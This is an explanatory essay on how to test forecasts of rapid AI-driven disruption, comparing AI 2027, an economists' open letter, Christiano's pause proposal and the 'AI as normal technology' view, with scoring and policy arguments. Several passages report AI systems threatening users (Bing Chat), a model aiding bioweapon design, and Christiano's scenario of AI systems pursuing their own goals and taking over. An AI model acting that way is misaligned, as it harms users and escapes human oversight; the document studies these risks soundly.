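# How to test forecasts of rapid AI-driven disruption before acting on them

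## What these forecasts claim and what testing one means

A forecast of rapid disruption is a claim, with a stated date or speed, that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause large economic or security changes within months or a few years. Governments usually wait for a change to appear in statistics before making policy about it, but people who forecast rapid disruption think AI will not leave time for that. Whether to believe them is partly an empirical question, which researchers can start to investigate before the predicted events are due if the forecasters' claims are clear.

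Some forecasts predict very large changes within a few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his colleagues wanted to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". In their story, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. By December 2027 it has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

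Others claim much less. In July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised an open letter. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the accompanying release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, and that the results could include large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed the broad support to the letter's "tight and vague" text. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, described the letter as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. That description is fair,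 since the letter qualifies every statement about the future with "may" or "could". But the signatories call for action based on those statements, so it still matters what evidence would support them.

### A forecast as a chain of claims

Both texts describe a chain of events in which AI systems gain a capability, AI speeds up AI research so that further capabilities come sooner, firms and attackers adopt the systems, and jobs, output or security then change. The scenario gives dates for every step.

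| Link | What happens in the scenario | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Trials of AI systems on long software tasks |
| AI research speeds up | Progress in algorithms runs at 1.5 times its normal speed in early 2026, 4 times in March 2027, 10 times in June, 50 times in September | Research output inside AI companies, with and without AI help |
| Adoption | A model ten times cheaper than its predecessor goes on sale in late 2026; China steals a more advanced one in February 2027 | Records of use by firms; reports of thefts and attacks |
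| Effects | Turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers in late 2026; hiring of new programmers nearly stops by July 2027 | Payroll data |

Forecasters most often measure AI capability by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the work. The figures come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, drew on METR's finding that the horizon on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. It projected that if the trend kept speeding up, AI systems could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability.

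AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI progress runs because AI systems help to produce it. The scenario's figures cover only better algorithms, which its authors take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary pace. The tenfold multiplier for June 2027 therefore means that AI progress as a whole runs about five times as fast. Anyone who checked the tenfold figure against overall progress would judge the forecast too high by a factor of two, even if it had come true.

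Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use by firms, governments and households. For attackers, the more useful measure is uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. In the scenario, an outside evaluator finds in July 2027 that a newly released model, once fine-tuned on public data about biological weapons, is alarmingly good at guiding amateurs through the design of one. That is a claim about uplift, and a trial with volunteers on a harmless stand-in task could test something close to it.

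The economists' letter covers the beginning and end of this chain but little of the middle. Its signatories don't have to believe that AI will speed up AI research, since ten years of progress at the present rate might be enough to produce what they describe. Their forecast does depend on adoption, because a system can't displace workers unless people use it.

Each link needs its own test because a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations put it into widely used products, and society measurably changes. Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and the human authors checked it. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that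 does most economically valuable work as well as people do) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may be a poor guide.

Experts' forecasts also show the gap between stages. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, the median was 2116, so a reader who confused the two dates would be off by 69 years. Sarma and colleagues note that the two questions differ in framing as well as in substance.

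A chain of predictions is also less likely to hold than it seems. If each of four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But some harms do not require every link. A model that helps with cyberattacks is dangerous whether or not it speeds up AI research, and one group of attackers with access is enough to cause harm. So a failed prediction about research speed would count heavily against the scenario's dates for late 2027, but much less against a warning about hackers.

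### Making a claim testable

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) opens with the example "AI is going to change everything." One listener might picture automated customer service and some retraining, while another pictures machines that surpass nearly all human intellectual work within a handful of years. Both can agree with the sentence, and nothing that happens will show either of them to be wrong. Ren and Khoja replaced it with a list of dated questions and gave a probability for each. In December 2025, for instance, they gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would complete software tasks that take people eight hours or more, with a success rate of at least 50% on METR's evaluations or other public ones.

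That prediction has the four parts a testable claim needs: a quantity, a date, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule set in advance for judging the prediction true or false.

The forecast "AI will wreck the job market for young programmers" is too vague to test unless "wreck" is replaced with a number that can be checked against a named source. One possible source is payroll data from the firm ADP, which Brynjolfsson uses for a dashboard that, Lichtenberg reports, follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. A testable version, with figures chosen only for illustration, might read: "By 31 December 2027 the number of US software developers aged 22 to 25 in ADP's data will be at least 20% below its level of December 2025, while the number aged 35 to 49 will have fallen by less than 5%. Probability: 35%." The forecast includes older developers because a general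 slump in the software business could otherwise make it come true without AI. Even with this comparison, the result would not show that AI was the cause, since firms in trouble often stop hiring juniors first. A careful author would also name a substitute source in case ADP changed its sample or stopped publishing.

The choice of measure can decide the result of a test, so a forecaster who doesn't specify one in advance can pick a convenient one afterwards. For example, a forecast about "jobs exposed to AI" could be tested with several measures of exposure. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five. Two are based on how people use AI assistants, and the others on expert judgement, ChatGPT's ratings and job advertisements. He found that they disagree most about the jobs people worry about, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

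Forecasts are hard to make precise, though. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, mentions a colleague who knew of at least five different working definitions of "human-level AGI". If forecasters leave such a term loose, they answer slightly different questions, but defining it precisely takes a lot of effort. Sempere's own group defined a "leading lab" as one that, within the past two years, had trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run at the time. That definition is clear enough to judge, but applying it still depends on somebody keeping good records of training runs. A question that a stranger can judge is also nearly always narrower than the idea behind it, and narrower criteria are easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues suspect this is one reason why prediction markets give earlier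 dates for AGI than expert surveys do. Asking several overlapping questions about the same idea helps, but it takes more work and is somewhat tedious.

A test also has to specify which forecast it is testing. A scenario describes a single path, and its writers may think another path is more likely overall. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 at publication. If no superhuman coder exists at the end of 2027, the scenario will have been wrong, and Lifland's forecast will have lost some credibility without being refuted. The team had also pushed its median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half in July 2025. Forecasters should revise their forecasts, but a fair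 test has to name the version and its date.

### Scoring probabilities

One outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, because things with a 35% chance happen about a third of the time. What people can do is score many predictions together. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean of the squared differences between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

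Here N is the number of questions, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

In three of their predictions, Ren and Khoja gave an 80% chance that an AI system would rewrite a large open-source program from C into Rust by the end of 2028, a 60% chance that AI systems would beat most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, and a 40% chance that a system would reliably spot a certain rule violation in videos of chess games by the end of 2026. Suppose the rewrite happens and the other two do not. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. Their mean is 0.56 / 3, or about 0.19, a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout.

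Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q but announces p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them occur. We can learn almost nothing about a forecaster's calibration from three questions, and even a few dozen give only a rough estimate. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

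Average scores can barely distinguish a forecaster who warns of a rare catastrophe from one who rules it out. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, a forecaster who always answers 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0196, and one who always answers 0%, giving no warning at all, gets 0.02. If the catastrophe comes in the last year, the forecaster who ruled it out has the better score for the first 49 years.

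An observation helps us choose between two forecasts only if they give it different probabilities. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one forecast than under its rival. If believers in rapid disruption give an event a 60% probability and doubters give it 15%, the ratio is 4, and seeing the event should move an undecided person towards the believers. Higher benchmark scores do little to separate the forecasts because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, people on both sides of the argument about current AI methods expect scores to keep rising. Flat productivity statistics are also weak evidence, because they fit equally well with a technology that spreads slowly and with one whose users are still reorganising their businesses before a boom. Good discriminating questions, which resolve soon and to which rival forecasts give clearly different probabilities,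 are scarce.

### When the answer comes too late

Someone who acts on a forecast that turns out wrong has responded to a false alarm, and someone who fails to act on one that turns out right has made a miss. False alarms can be hard to identify afterwards. If a government heeds a warning and its precautions work, the predicted harm never comes, and the warning looks like a false alarm. In principle, one could ask forecasters for the probability of harm if nobody acts, but, as Sempere notes, nobody can resolve that question once somebody has acted.

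Every measure also has a lead time, the time between deciding to take it and its first useful effect. The last useful date to decide is therefore the date of the disruption minus the lead time. Sarma and colleagues estimate that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. If they take three years, a legislature would have had to decide in mid-2024, before the scenario was published, to be ready for mass displacement in mid-2027. If the same disruption came in 2036, at the far end of the letter's ten years, the legislature could decide as late as 2033.

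One response is to choose a trigger in advance, meaning an observation that will start a stated action or a review. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. But AI companies hold the records that would show this share. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, and the public first gets a model from the new generation in July 2027. By then, algorithmic progress inside the company is already running at more than ten times its normal speed, and two months later it reaches 50 times.

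Korinek warned in the release for the economists' letter that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He may be wrong about how little time there is, but the early evidence for checking this is mostly indirect: benchmark results, surveys, and partial data on use. Mass unemployment among office workers would settle the argument about jobs, and a successful attack with an AI-designed weapon would settle the one about security, but by then it may be too late to prepare for either.

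## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Policymakers who act too soon on a warning about AI may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their scientific review for governments, prepared with help from more than 100 experts, makes no policy recommendations. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, so it is unclear which mistake is more likely.

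Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 some AI companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, without first establishing that the danger was real. People who favour early action want governments to take the same approach when waiting for proof could be disastrous, but they disagree about how far to go. Some ask only for research and preparation, others want companies to disclose more, and a few want AI development to pause.

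### Little warning and slow institutions

When something grows exponentially, most of the growth comes near the end. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a certain level and doubles every four months, the recent rate that Kokotajlo and colleagues used for the time horizon on coding tasks. The ability is at an eighth of the dangerous level a year before reaching it, and at half four months before. If a protective measure takes three years to put in place, a government must decide on it when the ability is at only about 1/500 of the dangerous level, or about 1/35 if the doubling time is seven months, and few governments would act on so weak a signal.

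This calculation assumes the growth continues, which is part of what people dispute. It also leaves out the time adoption takes, though Korinek doubts it will be long. In the release from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

Some disasters come without gradual build-up. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings, but they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. A clean record is even weaker evidence that AI is safe,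 because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

Institutions also take a long time to build. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints a July 2026 letter signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately across all the leading companies, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, and Mowshowitz notes that people can support the request even if they think there is too little evidence for one now. That makes it one of the easier forms of early action to defend, since the tools would be useful if disruption came quickly and fairly little would be lost if it didn't.

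If superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) is a year away and the necessary institutions take three years to build, starting today is not enough, and somebody would also have to delay superintelligence. Lifland (2026) draws this conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiating an international slowdown with China. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

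### Who holds the evidence, and how much to demand

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will turn up. Casper and colleagues doubt that it will without new rules, because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, since opposing lawyers can use internal documents in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns businesses of this risk, using the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault.

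Outsiders sometimes get access, as METR did for its recent report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. But a company that discloses voluntarily can stop, or disclose only what makes it look good.

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof makes matters worse. When California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that such models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. In a separate article, 17 researchers argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. That standard may be impossible to meet for an unprecedented event until it has happened. It also favours risks that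 are easy to measure, and the companies that would face regulation do or fund much of the research.

Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and the climate. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is little help in judging whether AI is dangerous. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings proved right, and the same demands for evidence would look sensible in cases where the warnings were false alarms. Epidemiologists had also linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, so the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that existed, whereas much of the evidence on the worst AI risks does not exist yet.

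The proposal by Casper and colleagues is more persuasive than the analogy. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring printed nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

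Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, risk assessments by independent third parties, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States one. They respond to the objection that the measures would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding ones. Others fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later, but Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work. They don't estimate the cost of compliance, but it would have to be very high to outweigh the value of what governments would learn.

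### What the economists' letter asks for

The signed statement "We Must Act Now", published by Fortune (2026), calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of radically more powerful AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people. It names no tax, benefit, law or agency and sets no deadline, so a government could fund one research centre and claim to have done what it asked.

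According to Lichtenberg, the signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Another signatory is the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who is known for his low estimates of what AI will add to productivity. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release, Acemoglu talks about redirecting AI to benefit workers, a goal people can share without expecting a sudden transformation. Cunningham, one of the organisers, describes the situation as "driving in the fog" and calls for a coordinated effort to make it clearer.

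The letter shows that economists with very different expectations think it worth preparing for a large change that may not come. The long list of names therefore isn't evidence that economists expect rapid disruption. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists a month before the letter, eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three expected a net gain.

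### Christiano's call for a pause

In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano said that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems under human control, and he used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but speaks for himself.

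In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In the lectures, he said that if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way, a takeover at some point would be "something like a coin flip".

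Paul Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI systems increasingly do the work of AI research, so they improve faster and then do still more of it. According to extracts in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he had recently changed his mind about the speed of this process because of how well AI systems performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's report on Anthropic.

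He wants AI companies to pause further progress in algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief can copy. He wants this partly so that companies will be able to pause later, when they may have built something dangerous. He thinks a company that held back a dangerous system today would stand a good chance of having it stolen. If China stole it, the company would be in a close race and could no longer stop without falling behind, even if it saw its own models going wrong. He also doubts that companies' methods of assessing risk are good enough to detect the danger in time.

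The argument about theft doesn't depend on Christiano's exact probabilities, only on a fair chance that someone will need to stop later. But it supports better security more directly than it supports a pause, since companies could improve security while continuing their research. The case for stopping research in the meantime depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive. Christiano admits that he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events for estimating this, and he calls any such number a subjective opinion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares many of his worries. But in a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

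### Could this reasoning justify anything?

Comparing stakes doesn't help a government tell a serious warning from a silly one, because anyone can describe a catastrophe so large that waiting seems reckless, and then add that proof would come too late. This is true even if the researcher Katja Grace is right to call the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026).

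Casper and colleagues have a good answer because they ask for so little. They argue that an alarming claim with weak evidence justifies a closer look, and that their 15 measures would help whichever risk turned out to be real. Christiano can't give the same answer for a pause, because a pause restricts what developers may do. Under Casper and colleagues' distinction, poor understanding could be a reason to postpone one.

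Christiano can say that a 10% risk within a year is far larger than the tiny probabilities that make such arguments absurd. Some people who expect slower progress also take the danger seriously. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI-driven research would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the world needs a workable plan in either case. That conclusion is reasonable if the true chance is anywhere near 20%, but both figures are personal estimates rather than measurements, and a plan is a much smaller commitment than a pause.

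Early action can also be temporary. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and the company would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January. If the worry proves unfounded, training will have started some weeks later than planned.

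### What a quiet 2027 would cost the forecasters

People who hear repeated warnings and see nothing happen may stop listening. A pause that came too early could be especially damaging, because voters who thought it pointless would be less willing to accept another.

In *AI #194* (2026), Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects critics to declare the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes without upheaval. He accepts that the forecasters should then lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance, while others were 99% sure Clinton would win. A Clinton victory would have been only 1.4 times as probable on their forecast as on his (0.99 / 0.71), so it would have been weak evidence that theirs was better.

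The same calculation applies to Christiano's forecast. Suppose a doubter gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving within the year, against his one in three. If it doesn't arrive, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in the doubter's favour (0.99 / 0.67), so one year without it should hardly change anyone's mind. But the ratios multiply, so if a forecaster gave a one-in-three chance every year for five years and superintelligence never arrived, the combined ratio would be about 7. The objection is therefore weak against a single warning, but it becomes strong when somebody keeps repeating the warning with only the date changed.

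The forecasters have also made predictions that critics can check. Kokotajlo told Patel that he expects superintelligence in 2027, so a quiet year would count against him more than against Christiano. Erdil expects AI systems that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, and he would lose some credibility if they couldn't. Christiano raised his estimate because of evidence about research, so he should lower it if later measurements show that AI is speeding up research less than METR's report suggested. He wants such measurements urgently, to learn whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. If companies take his advice and slow down, however, a quiet 2027 will be weak evidence about whether he was right.

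## The case for waiting for effects in the world

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor told members of the *AI 2027* team that 2027 would look much like 2025. They give their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades.

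*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that disappointing new models and breakthroughs are not evidence for or against its view, which doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. It argues that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when companies develop it. If so, governments have time to watch how people use AI and respond, and test scores are a poor guide to when they should act.

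### Four stages, each with its own delays

Narayanan divides AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. In software, which took up AI early, the important products were coding agents, which write and test code with little supervision. Programmers first used them casually and have since developed more careful methods. In the last stage, firms might write their own software instead of buying it, though Narayanan calls this speculation. He thinks the last stage has hardly begun and expects it to take decades.

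Unreliable products are one cause of delay. An agent that succeeds on 70% of a set of tasks may complete the same 70% every time, so a firm can hand those tasks over. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any of them, so somebody has to check everything. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between these cases. His team therefore measured reliability separately, including whether agents still worked after small changes in their surroundings and whether they detected their own failures. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

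Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests gave the tool part of the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

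Even a reliable product speeds up only the part of a job that it does. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need, testing, and maintaining the delivered software. If AI made coding and debugging ten times faster and nothing else faster, a project would still take 70% of its former time (2/3 + 1/30), and engineers would be about 1.4 times as productive. This limit disappears if AI learns to do the other two-thirds as well, as people who forecast rapid disruption expect.

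Adoption also looks slower when measured by hours of use instead of number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. These figures are one to two years old, so they show early adoption, not its current pace.

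### What happened in electric factories

Most of the historical support comes from electricity, where Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but David found that the gains from electricity did not show up in productivity figures until about 1920, almost four decades later.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric one, which saved them little. The real advantage of electricity was that owners could send power wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the machines in the order of production. To use that advantage, they had to redesign their buildings, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to work out the details by experiment.

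Narayanan thinks companies that expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for workers are repeating the factory owners' first mistake. The comparison helps explain why a powerful technology can be in wide use for years without much effect on productivity, but it is a weaker guide to how long the delay will last. Some of the 40 years was presumably spent building power stations and laying cables, whereas a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people through connections they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one delay, but they think it has made adoption only slightly faster, because people and organisations still have to change their habits.

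### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI system might be able to help a firm reorganise to use it, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory. It could write the software that connects it to the firm's records, interview employees about knowledge nobody has written down, and train them to work with it. Disruption also might not depend on old firms reorganising, if new firms designed around AI could take their customers. The long delays of the past would then be weak evidence about AI, because people had to do all the work of adapting to earlier technologies.

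Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better system can't remove them. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the cost of not modernising it is enormous and well known. Some changes need new laws, or agreement among organisations with conflicting interests. AI companies have also begun to do the slow work themselves. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their business.

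The reply is convincing for medicine and aviation, but less so for office work that needs no licence or trial, where a client can switch to a cheaper supplier within weeks. Part of Narayanan's answer to the idea of AI systems running companies is that such a future would be dystopian even if the systems did what people wanted, and that policy should prevent it. He and Kapoor describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". That makes it harder to test, because if governments ignored the advice and change came quickly, people could blame either the governments or the forecast.

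They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems start improving themselves. In his keynote, Narayanan claimed only that the thesis holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs.

### Where the two camps agree and disagree

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop whose participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Both teams then worked with the researcher Nicholas Carlini on *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an article in Asterisk about what they agreed on.

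Both teams agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years, the results will not be normal at all. Both thought AI systems might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Neither result would therefore do much to show which team is right.

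At the time, both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027.

| Question | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Are benchmarks good evidence about real work? | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean that AI can replace people in the job |
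| How could strong AGI come about? | Current progress is leading towards it | Only through long experience of real-world use, which limits the pace |
| What if AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | A lack of real-world data, or other bottlenecks, could hold it back |
| How can people keep AI under control? | Other controls will fail against strong AGI, so developers must solve alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend) | Alignment helps, but other controls will help to manage the effects of AI |

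The joint article does not list observations that would change either team's mind, and its authors were still working on measures that could tell the two futures apart. The clearest test they offer is whether strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if it were developed and deployed within ten years, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful, but by then it would be too late for a government to prepare. One of the other team's predictions would clearly have failed if AI systems fully automated AI research and progress did not speed up much.

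Some signs could come earlier. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan told an interviewer he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That account is second-hand, and people could argue for a long time about whether an assistant met the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Ren and Khoja, by contrast, gave a 60% chance that AI would beat most trained humans at this by the end of November 2026. This question could help distinguish the two views, but someone would first have to define "meaningfully" and decide whether AI must beat individuals or teams.

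### Preparing without restricting

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act before the effects arrive by building resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They recommend funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts, requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more, protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies because they would help whichever forecast is right. Casper and colleagues proposed many of the same measures when they argued against waiting for evidence.

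But some of what Narayanan and Kapoor count as resilience would help only if they are right. For example, they favour open release of models because it promotes competition and gives defenders better tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But changing course would be difficult, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

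Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) compares such limits with controls on nuclear weapons, which are hard to make without enriched uranium. AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and they believe rival states can match the leading models within months. They would rather put many defences close to the possible harm. For example, a model can't determine whether the person requesting a persuasive email is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check incoming messages for suspicious patterns.

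They also think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are such beliefs, because they rest on neither similar past events nor a precise model. Christiano concedes this about his own numbers. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to choose whether to impose restrictions, and postponing them also assumes that disaster is unlikely in the meantime.

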